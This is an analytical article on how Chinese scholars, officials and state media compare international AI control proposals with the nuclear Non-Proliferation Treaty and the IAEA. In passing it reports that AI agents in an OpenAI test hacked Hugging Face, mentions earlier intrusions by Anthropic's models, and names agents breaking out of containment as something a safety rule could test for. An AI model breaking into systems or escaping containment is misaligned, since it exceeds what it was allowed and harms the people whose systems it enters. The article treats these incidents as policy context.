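# Chinese comparisons of AI control proposals with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

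## The treaty, the atomic agency and the AI proposals compared with them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is a 1968 agreement that recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since 2023, companies, campaigners and diplomats have proposed international controls on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of them modelled on nuclear controls. Some Chinese scholars, officials and state media compare these proposals with the NPT, saying that they too would divide states into permanent haves and have-nots.

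Chinese writers disagree about the nuclear precedent for controlling AI. Some object to the treaty's hierarchy of nuclear and non-nuclear states, some think AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the model to work, and others want to copy parts of it. A good deal of Chinese writing also uses nuclear language loosely, or complains of technological monopoly without mentioning the treaty, and is easily mistaken for a comparison with it. The treaty also recognizes China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, which further complicates the comparison.

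### How the treaty sorts states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose full text is published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. The third paragraph of Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty doesn't list these states, but five countries met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff.

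India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cutoff date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state. If India joined now, it would have to join as a state without nuclear weapons unless the treaty were amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any one of the five can block a change to the date.

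The treaty gives nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states different duties. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, build or seek them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear material. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply.

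In return, the states without weapons got promises. Article IV recognises peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" of all parties, and those able to help others develop it undertake to do so, with particular regard to poorer regions. Article V offered the states without weapons peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost, with no charge for the research behind the devices. Under Article VI every party, including the five nuclear powers, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty uses an exact date to define who counts as a nuclear power, but the Article VI mandate had no timeline, as Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk.

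The 1968 text did not make the arrangement permanent, though. Article X required a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely, and China, by then a member, supported the decision. The "permanent" in the treaty comparison comes at least as much from that decision as from the original bargain.

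Other countries besides China have been uneasy about the treaty from the start. In the General Assembly vote of 1968, which the IAEA printed alongside the treaty text, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and 21 states abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, France and India. The People's Republic of China could not vote because it did not yet have a seat at the United Nations.

### The agency came first

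The IAEA is eleven years older than the treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and governments established it in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. That purpose does not require two classes of state, and a government can accept the agency's inspections without joining the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency but have never joined the treaty. China joined the agency in 1984, eight years before it joined the treaty, and according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards.

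The agency has less power than its reputation suggests. Robichaud explains in Asterisk that under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares which materials and facilities it will submit to inspection, and the IAEA cannot impose conditions that the state has not accepted. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in the 1990s, when the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more data and quicker access. It also applies only in states that accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count. China completed its legal procedures for the protocol in 2002, before any of the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states.

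The agency also involved power politics. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the emerging world order. In Röhrlich's view, those who build rules for a technology are always claiming leadership in it as well. One could object to an atomic agency for AI on that ground without bringing in the treaty.

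Many AI proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but their critics respond as if they were modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is only partly a confusion, because inspectors need an obligation to check, and someone has to write it. For most states, the nuclear obligation comes from Article III of the treaty, which binds non-nuclear-weapon states and exempts nuclear-weapon states. If a proposal describes the inspectors but not the rule they would check, readers can easily assume that it would be the treaty's rule.

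### China, from critic to defender

Official Chinese commentary in June 1968, a few weeks before the signing, called the treaty a fraud by the United States and the Soviet Union, imposed on the non-nuclear states to bind them hand and foot. It cited an old saying that magistrates may burn down houses while the common people may not even light a lamp. It objected that the superpowers could go on making and stockpiling bombs, with no promise not to use them against countries that had none, while those countries would lose the right to arm themselves in self-defence and face restrictions even on peaceful nuclear energy.

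Sha Zukang, who led China's negotiators at the 1995 conference, recalled the old attitude more mildly in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). China had taken no part in negotiating the treaty, which predated the People's Republic's entry into the United Nations. Sha thought it natural to ask, "Why should we join?" Many in China thought the treaty discriminatory and noticed that it contained no promise by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first.

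Accounts of why Beijing changed its mind differ in emphasis. State media present the change as a matter of principle. According to CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, China had realised by the 1980s that the treaty was good for world peace and development. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang Tianjiao (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives more self-interested reasons. He writes that China wanted to integrate into the international system, saw that proliferation would harm its own development and found that staying outside the treaty was hurting it diplomatically. Sha remembers the superpowers' arms agreements and a sense in Beijing that a big country should show it was willing to cooperate, which fits Jiang's account better than CGTN's. China acceded on 9 March 1992, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France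 to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). France followed in August, which brought all five recognised nuclear states into the treaty.

The argument in Beijing continued after China joined the treaty. Sha had worked for years with the American envoy Thomas Graham towards indefinite extension, but when he arrived in New York in 1995 he learned that his government had just decided to support twenty-five years at most. Supporters of the shorter term argued, as many developing countries did, that the treaty justified the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states, so extending it indefinitely would let those states keep them indefinitely. They also argued that rich countries had not kept their promise to help with nuclear energy.

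Sha says that three arguments turned the decision round:

- Many sponsors of the motion for indefinite extension were small, poor countries on good terms with China, which counted itself a developing country and did not like to oppose them.
- A twenty-five-year term would tell other states that they had twenty-five years to prepare a bomb.
- The sponsors already made up the simple majority that the treaty required, so the matter was as good as settled.

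Sha was recalling these events two decades later and is the hero of his own account, so it should be read with caution. But the objection he describes overcoming is very close to the treaty comparison, and Chinese officials were weighing it in 1995 about a treaty that gave China a privileged position. Sha describes China as "sandwiched" between the other nuclear powers and the developing countries, which tended to regard all five nuclear powers, including China, as bad guys.

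China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the treaty a "cornerstone" in both *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) and *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the national report that China prepared for the treaty's 2026 review conference. Three paragraphs after calling the treaty a cornerstone, the ministry says that China had to build its own bomb, partly to "break the nuclear monopoly". It evidently sees no conflict between these positions. It also wants all nuclear-weapon states to declare publicly that they do not seek to keep their weapons for ever.

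In practice, China now helps to defend the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that it used to denounce. CGTN (2026) reported that at the review conference in New York in May 2026, China voiced concern about a non-nuclear-weapon state whose representatives had talked of acquiring the bomb. A year earlier, the Chinese delegation had circulated a position paper, published in Huanqiu's *就充分发挥《不扩散核武器条约》服务和平与发展时代作用,中国代表团提出四点内容*, in which it urged countries outside the treaty to join soon as states without nuclear weapons. In the same paper, the delegation attacked countries that draw ideological lines, stretch the idea of national security and use export controls for economic decoupling, all in the name of nonproliferation. It also defended peaceful nuclear energy as a right of every state, especially those in the global South.

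Chinese officials still criticise the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but their objection has changed. Beijing accepts the division for now, objects to making it permanent, and objects much more strongly to the use of nonproliferation to restrict civilian technology. Scholars can criticise the treaty more freely. Jiang, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, still says it "institutionalizes a hierarchical distinction" between states, contrary to the principle of sovereign equality, but proposes a remedy that begins with a summit convened by the five recognised nuclear powers. A Chinese author who compares an AI proposal to the NPT may be criticising or praising it, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the text.

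### From OpenAI's post to the United Nations

In the AI proposals, compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the total used in its training run. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. Licensing requires a developer or exporter to get official permission before training, releasing or exporting an AI system or its chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. "IAEA for AI" is a loose label for any proposed international body, modelled on the atomic agency, that would inspect, license or limit advanced AI.

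The label goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. On 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for work on superintelligence. By this they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

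The three founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. They expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily first, and individual countries to put it into effect later. They wanted no licences or audits for companies or open-source projects below the threshold. The post does not mention the NPT, list countries or set a cut-off date.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon lent his support, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper also says that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after OpenAI's post, and it expects a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead.

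Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were again common by September 2026, as governments gathered for the General Assembly after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A candidate for secretary-general wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the *Time* essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, Ahmet Üzümcü, cited nuclear weapons among the global risks that the world has governed before. The campaigner Andrea Miotti went further and called for a ban on superintelligent AI in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

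In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called on every country to license AI companies both before they develop a system and before they release it. He also asked governments to halt the most dangerous lines of development and to shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. National governments would run these measures, without a world agency. The same statement records more modest steps by governments that week. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme.

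Scepticism about an agency extends beyond Washington. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, interviewed for Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), thought an AI equivalent of the atomic agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. No AI regime exists, so only proposals can be accused of copying the NPT, and most of them are a few paragraphs long.

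### What stands for what

Comparing any of these proposals with the treaty requires deciding which parts of the two correspond. The closest matches are as follows.

| In the nuclear order | Nearest counterpart in the AI proposals |
|---|---|
| The bomb | A frontier model, or a future superintelligence |
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Compute |
| The cut-off of 1 January 1967 | A compute or capability threshold, or the moment when new licences stop |
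| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | The states whose companies already train frontier models |
| IAEA inspectors | An IAEA for AI, with powers to audit and test |
| Peaceful technology under Article IV | Access to models and chips, and capacity building |
| Disarmament talks under Article VI | A cap or halt that also binds the leaders |

The comparison between compute and fissile material is the easiest of these to defend. Robichaud observes in Asterisk that AI developers depend on large clusters of chips, much as bomb-makers depend on highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from a few kinds of plant. Outsiders can locate and observe the clusters, but it is much harder for them to tell what the chips are doing. The comparison with nuclear inspectors is weaker for the same reason. The IAEA knows what a safe reactor looks like and which activities lead towards a weapon, whereas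 Robichaud found no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe.

The counterpart to Article IV would be access to AI technology and capacity building, meaning training, equipment and technical help for countries with little AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists shared benefits among the four functions that AI governance should serve. OpenAI's founders made no such offer to states in their 2023 post, where the closest thing to a right of peaceful use is the freedom left to projects below the threshold. Aguirre welcomed calls for capacity building, but none of the four demands in the statement provides for it. A poor country that accepted inspections without these benefits would get less than the NPT promised it in 1968. The proposals more often include restraint on those leading in AI. Aguirre's halt would be one form of it, and OpenAI's founders suggested that the leading developers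 might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

The NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states are harder to match with an equivalent in the AI proposals, because the treaty binds governments while OpenAI's founders wrote about "efforts", which can include companies and joint projects. A distinction between projects also separates countries only because so few countries develop advanced AI systems and chips, and nobody has settled which group China would belong to.

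The treaty's cut-off date is the hardest item in the table to match, and the comparison depends on it most. A compute threshold resembles the date in dividing actors into two groups, but it differs in whom it burdens and who can cross it. The NPT requires states without the bomb to accept inspection, while OpenAI's plan would send inspectors only to those above the threshold. No state has been able to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state since the end of 1966, whereas anyone with enough chips can cross a compute threshold. On paper, then, a threshold creates no privileged class. It would create one if crossing it required a licence that early developers already held and latecomers could not get. The licence would then have the same effect as the 1967 date, and the states that controlled the licensing body would decide whether anyone else could join them.

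## The charge that AI controls would create a new class of privileged states

Chinese writers who make this charge usually start from timing rather than from any treaty. They argue that the country leading in AI when governments settle the rules will have the most say over what counts as safe, and will probably define safety as whatever it already does. Other countries will then have to catch up under rules that suit the leader.

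Li Yuhua makes the fullest case in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu. Li was responding to a 12 September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in frontier AI. Altman and the xAI founder Elon Musk backed him within a day. Li asks whether safety thresholds, once they become rules, would build the current lead into the future industrial order.

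The argument starts with companies. Anthropic has invested heavily in testing its models and assessing their risks. If governments make this work compulsory, Anthropic becomes something like a referee in a game it is also playing, and its past spending pays off many times over. Li notes that the company spent more on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Amodei's plan also asks for third-party assessments, common safety standards among the leading firms, and help with antitrust laws that might stop those firms from coordinating.

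Li also argues that a "common slowdown" between countries would depend on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification. American industry already has standards for these, which could become the international template and leave China less room to catch up. If China refused to join, the United States would accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety. Li calls this a Hongmen banquet, after a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed.

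Amodei himself supplied the best evidence for this reading. According to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he wrote that a global slowdown should, at least in the near term, protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machinery out of Chinese hands, stop smugglers, and act against the remote use of data centres abroad.

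One can make the charge without assuming bad faith, though. Large safety teams and constant audits are expensive, and while big firms can absorb the cost, a start-up might never reach the frontier. Li attributes this worry to American venture investors, especially David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic not to pretend that they needed a pause in antitrust law when they wanted a cartel.

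Rules that shut out start-ups create a privileged class of states only if the companies they favour are concentrated in very few countries, and Chinese scholars think they are. *分化的南方*, a report for Fudan University by Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), describes four inequalities that constrain the global South: entry depends on compute and chips, a few places account for most frontier innovation, countries must adapt to several sets of outside rules at once, and they have limited influence in multilateral bodies. Under these conditions, even a rule that treated every applicant alike would favour the countries that already have the chips and laboratories.

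### How many sources name the treaty

Sixteen Chinese texts from 2023 to 2026 either complain that AI controls or technology restrictions favour those already ahead, or discuss AI in nuclear terms. Very little of this material makes a comparison with the NPT.

| How the text makes its point | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names the NPT in a warning about AI controls | 1 |
| Uses nuclear or arms-control language without naming the NPT | 3 |
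| Speaks only of monopoly, exclusive groups, containment or hegemony | 12 |

Chinese-language searches found no second text that names the treaty. The twelve texts in the bottom row are two official statements, two academic works and eight press pieces, all eight published within four days in September 2026. Five of the press pieces came from Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, or from Hu Xijin, its former editor. This is good evidence of one newspaper's position but weaker evidence of a national debate.

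The two complaints lead to different remedies. Someone who objects to an American monopoly might be satisfied if the United States sold more chips or the United Nations ran the inspections, while critics of another NPT are worried about a legal division between states that outlasts the circumstances that produced it.

### The article that names it

The only text in the top row is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), an article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published in a Peking University journal. Most of it is about the technical and historical differences between AI and nuclear technology. Su and Jia mention the treaty while discussing Cold War analogies, as an example of interstate agreements made under American and Soviet leadership. They think applying this model to AI would reinforce the idea that great powers should be in charge, and would neglect other countries and organisations.

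They also warn that nuclear comparisons readily bring to mind the limits that the NPT put on nuclear testing by countries that developed late. This, they say, would give governments a stronger motive to rush ahead while the rules for AI are still immature, which would waste resources and feed an arms race.

The reference to testing is slightly imprecise, because the bans on testing are in other treaties, but this does not weaken the argument.

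Su and Jia are predicting how governments will behave. They argue that if governments expect an AI agency to hold latecomers down, just announcing a proposal meant to prevent a race could help start one. They do not accuse anyone of designing a hierarchy or say that the agency would in fact hold latecomers down.

The nuclear cut-off date makes Su and Jia's warning plausible, since China tested a bomb in time to qualify and India did not. But a government would rush to develop AI only if it believed that controls were coming, that it could reach the frontier before they arrived, and that doing so would bring a lasting privilege. Whether early arrival brings a lasting privilege depends on the design of the controls. A freeze on new licences would give governments a strong reason to hurry, while a threshold that anyone may cross would not. Su and Jia do not apply their warning to any particular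 proposal or give an example of a government that has sped up for this reason. The warning is one sentence in an article of more than twenty pages, and the direct Chinese case for the treaty comparison currently depends on it.

However, critics in China did not invent the idea of an NPT for AI. The research paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explores four institutions for governing frontier AI with the help of compute controls. The fourth, also named in the full title, is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI". A Chinese reader who sees that partnership next to an NPT could reasonably wonder which countries would be included.

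One other text raises every part of the treaty comparison, but none of its contributors puts the parts together. In January 2026 Global Times asked three scholars whether the age of arms control was ending, for the roundtable *“军控时代”正在走向终结吗* (2026). Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms-control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, credited the nonproliferation system with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states far below the 25 to 30 that people in the 1960s expected within twenty years, but said that Western double standards and discrimination had damaged its authority. He Qisong, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, wrote that Washington sees arms control as a way to restrict others while developing itself, and named AI among the fields in which the United States thinks it is ahead. Zhang Jiadong of Fudan wanted red lines for AI in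 military decisions.

### Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons

The most developed use of nuclear language is a Global Times editorial of 23 July 2026, *“核能”还是“核武”？中美AI比的是什么*. It discusses a New York Times opinion article that suggested the United States treats frontier AI as a nuclear weapon, to be closely guarded, while China treats it as nuclear energy, with manageable risks and benefits worth spreading. The Global Times found the metaphor interesting, though perhaps inexact, and adopted it.

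The Global Times editorial argues that viewing AI as a weapon leads to controls on chip exports, ever tighter access to frontier models and suspicion of open-source development. Its main worry is the view's exclusivity. It says people who think of AI as a bomb assume that security comes only through monopoly, that a rival's progress is their own loss, and that the competition must end with one side overwhelming the other. The newspaper concedes that this thinking once sustained a balance of terror, but doubts that it can work for a technology that spreads much faster.

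The editorial presents the nuclear-energy view as the opposite. It argues that humanity kept nuclear power despite its dangers and managed them through international standards, shared technology and safety regulation. It calls for AI to develop in the same way, with more participants in governance, technology that outsiders can examine, and rules that improve with practice. Its example of openness is Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that its developer published the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.

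The editorial does not address a difficulty with this half of the metaphor. Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are not governed separately, because the same plants can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. Safeguards cover civilian facilities for this reason. A country that wants AI treated like nuclear energy has therefore chosen a model that includes inspections and a formal division between two kinds of state. The editorial mentions neither the treaty nor the agency, so its position on them is unclear.

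The NPT recognised five nuclear powers, including two bitter rivals of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, so "monopoly" is not quite the right word for what it created. The editorial is about one country trying to keep a technology to itself, and its examples are American national policies rather than proposals for an international body. It is coherent as an argument against chip controls, but much less relevant to whether an inspectorate open to all states would create a privileged class.

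Li Yuhua's commentary also discusses a nuclear comparison, made by Amodei, who likened a limit on the speed of frontier AI to the strategic arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Li took this to mean that America could slow down a little as long as China did not close the gap. The arms talks were a bargain in which two roughly equal powers both accepted limits. The NPT would have been a more natural comparison for an author who wanted to describe a hierarchy of haves and have-nots.

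State television has drawn on nuclear history without objecting to a privileged class of states. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a CCTV programme of 5 October, covered the meeting in Washington at which Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CCTV compared the channel with the hotline that Moscow and Washington opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and told viewers that the threat from AI was in several respects comparable to that from nuclear weapons. The comparison puts China in the Soviet Union's place, as one of two powers that manage a danger on everyone's behalf, and so inside any privileged class. Other countries hardly figure as decision-makers.

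### Monopoly, small clubs and hegemony

Chinese officials were complaining about exclusion before most of the proposals existed in any detail. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, António Guterres called for an international regulator similar to the IAEA, as Su and Jia recount. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said there that certain developed countries were pursuing technological hegemony, building exclusive small clubs and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. Zhang was criticizing what those countries were already doing, not Guterres's proposed agency, and he wanted the United Nations to have the central coordinating role.

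China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, restated the complaint as a set of principles. It says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. The same document supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

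Neither text mentions the NPT, but similar wording appears in Chinese nuclear diplomacy, as in the delegation's 2025 position paper. Chinese diplomats make much the same complaint in both fields, and in the nuclear field they make it while defending the treaty. When a Chinese official says "exclusive groups", it is therefore usually not an attack on the NPT.

Academic writing on the global South supports the wider grievance. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, study "sovereign AI", meaning state-led AI governance, using Brazil and Indonesia as cases. They argue that countries need a stronger international voice to keep others from monopolising technical standards and governance rules. Like Cai and Guan, they describe inequality that already exists. Their work shows why many governments would distrust a new control regime, but not that such a regime would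 make the inequality worse, and one that came with real technical help might reduce it.

### Answers to the slowdown calls of 2026

He Yi, writing for the state broadcaster's international news service, traces how American calls to slow AI down grew louder through the summer in *“AI要减速”是美国人的阴谋，我们千万要警惕！* (2026). In June, Anthropic asked the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated and verifiable pause. In late July, more than a thousand employees and researchers at technology companies urged the US government to promote international cooperation that would allow more time for safety work. Amodei's essay in September drew by far the sharpest Chinese response, partly because it included demands about China.

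The first reactions treated the essay as a move against Chinese AI. On 13 September, the headline of Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accused America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Global Times editorial said Amodei wanted to curb China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to exclude it from global AI governance. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

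Two days later the newspaper widened the charge in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese analysts argued that American politicians who rejected a slowdown and American executives who wanted one were after the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that those who are ahead and find it harder to stay there "want everyone else to slow down", but he predicted that no company would slow down. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries will do to the United States what it would do to them.

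China's foreign ministry responded more mildly. Asked about the slowdown, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance, and called for open and inclusive AI development. Guancha's article also quotes a ministry protest against attacks and smears on China, but the ministry issued that protest on 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay.

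He Yi's article shows why these texts should not be judged by their headlines. Its headline calls the slowdown an American plot. In the body, He Yi asks whether the companies want to hold back rivals and raise the barrier for latecomers, but also lists real failures, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and earlier intrusions by Anthropic's models. He Yi cites the Atlantic both for the suspicion that the motive is commercial and for the caution that the warning is more than a business strategy.

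None of the Chinese responses found from September or early October mentions the NPT, including Hu Xijin's column of 14 September and Qi's long report. Reuters does not mention it either in its account of the editorial. The most common historical reference is the Cold War, which stands for rivalry and containment. This suits the writers' purpose better than the NPT, which might remind readers that China benefits from it.

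Some of the reasoning in these articles is also impossible to test. If an American slowdown and an American refusal to slow down are both containment, then nothing the United States does about the pace of AI could count against the charge. Ma's two remarks also conflict, because a slowdown that no company will carry out cannot freeze today's ranking, although talk of one might still help to justify export controls.

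### Does an advantage prove that the safety concern is false?

Hu Xijin, a critic of Amodei, first denied that Amodei's essay came from any awakened sense of responsibility towards humanity. But the same column, *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), described Amodei as faced with a technology he could not control. The next day, in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu accepted that Amodei did want to remove a risk by slowing frontier AI, but wrote that he had a second aim, to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI.

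This is a better argument than the headline version about a plot. Someone can benefit from a rule and still be right about the danger it addresses. The benefit is a good reason to check the evidence, which here includes incidents that Chinese state media have reported as real. Global Times also said in its July editorial that China does not deny the risks of AI.

Sacks proposed a test of whether OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe that their models are dangerous. If they do, they can slow down on their own. Li Yuhua is just as suspicious of the companies, but unintentionally explains why this test fails. Li describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would like relief from the race, but none dares to slow down first because the others would pull ahead. A company that fears its models would therefore act the same way as one that only claims to, continuing development while asking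 for a rule that binds everyone.

The part of Amodei's plan that favours the leader is the part on chips, smuggling and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A slowdown at the frontier does not by itself favour the leader. Li points out that Musk's company xAI, which is behind, would gain time to catch up if the leaders paused for a few months. The same must hold for China. Hu cites an estimate that Chinese models are three to six months behind, so a six-month American pause might erase the lead. According to Li, Trump opposed the slowdown, arguing that China would benefit most from it.

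The critics have a strong point here. The incidents in He Yi's article happened at American companies while they were testing American models, so refusing to sell chips to China would not have prevented any of them. Amodei's answer, as Guancha reports it, is that an American slowdown could give China a geopolitical advantage if China did not slow down too, so any agreement would need strict verification. On that view, export controls give the United States time to slow down without giving China that advantage. This reasoning is consistent, and the analysts in Qi's report call for coordination among the major economies without explaining how either side would check on the other.

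The safety argument for keeping America ahead in AI depends on a premise that Beijing could never accept. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. If he believes this, he may be entirely sincere in treating an American lead as a safety measure. Other safety rules can apply equally to laboratories in every country, such as a test of whether a laboratory's agents break out of their containment. A rule meant to keep America ahead would exclude Chinese laboratories because they are Chinese, however safe their systems were.

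The charge of hierarchy still applies if everyone involved is honest, and it is more persuasive without the accusation of a plot. Proving that the danger is real does not answer it either. The spread of nuclear weapons was a real danger in 1968, and the treaty that restrained it was unequal. Guo Xiaobing credits the nonproliferation system with keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states and, in the same essay, complains that the West has run it in a discriminatory way.

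## The argument that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the model to work

An AI treaty that gave every state the same rights would answer the charge of hierarchy, but not Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's main objection. Their 2025 article also warns about latecomers, but most of it argues that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for nuclear controls to work on it, however fair they were.

Su and Jia expect controls copied from nuclear technology to do harm in two ways. Strict controls would confine knowledge and resources to a small circle, widening the gap between countries and eventually slowing the research itself. Controls designed for bombs and reactors would also fail to cover the ways AI goes wrong, leaving serious dangers unmanaged. The first concern overlaps with the complaint about privileged states, while the second would apply even if only one country had AI.

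### Production, risk and control

Su and Jia explain how the technologies differ using a distinction from Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes thought that nuclear power needs a central authority, because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suits loose, self-organised management. Su and Jia group AI with solar power because AI researchers build on one another's published code and nobody can list a model's uses in advance. Nuclear technology, by contrast, came out of secret laboratories, and people know beforehand what it can be used for.

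Many international relations theorists hold that a country gains power by mastering the leading technology of its age before others do. Su and Jia side with newer work that puts more weight on how widely a technology spreads through an economy. They note that electrification took fifty years to raise productivity. If a technology's benefits come mostly from its spread, a regime built to prevent that spread would give up most of them.

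Su and Jia's account of open code describes AI research as a whole better than it describes the training of frontier models, which takes enormous data centres that few companies can afford. A defender of the nuclear model can accept their whole account and still want to control the data centres.

Su and Jia's contrast between kinds of risk is harder to answer. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where it lies, which they call "information asymmetry". With AI they find "common ignorance", meaning that no one, including regulators, can accurately predict what the risks are or where they will appear. Inspection works well for locating a known danger, but it helps much less when inspectors don't know what to look for. Su and Jia also think ignorance makes cooperation between rivals harder. The nuclear powers could compete over weapons and still work together against their spread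 because the limits of that competition were clear, whereas no such agreed limit exists for AI.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after the article appeared, so an inspector would now have at least one definite thing to test for. Regulators also have a partial way around the remaining uncertainty. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use training compute as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a system can do only after a company has trained it. A compute threshold helps regulators choose which projects to inspect, but it doesn't define what would count as failing the inspection, so Su and Jia's point still holds in a narrower form.

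Lastly, Su and Jia say nuclear technology calls for centralised control, whereas AI has produced a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies and rules with no central authority. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China regulate AI differently, and Su and Jia see little reason to expect them to converge. They list risk grading, audits and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, among the methods already in use.

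I find this the weakest of the three contrasts.

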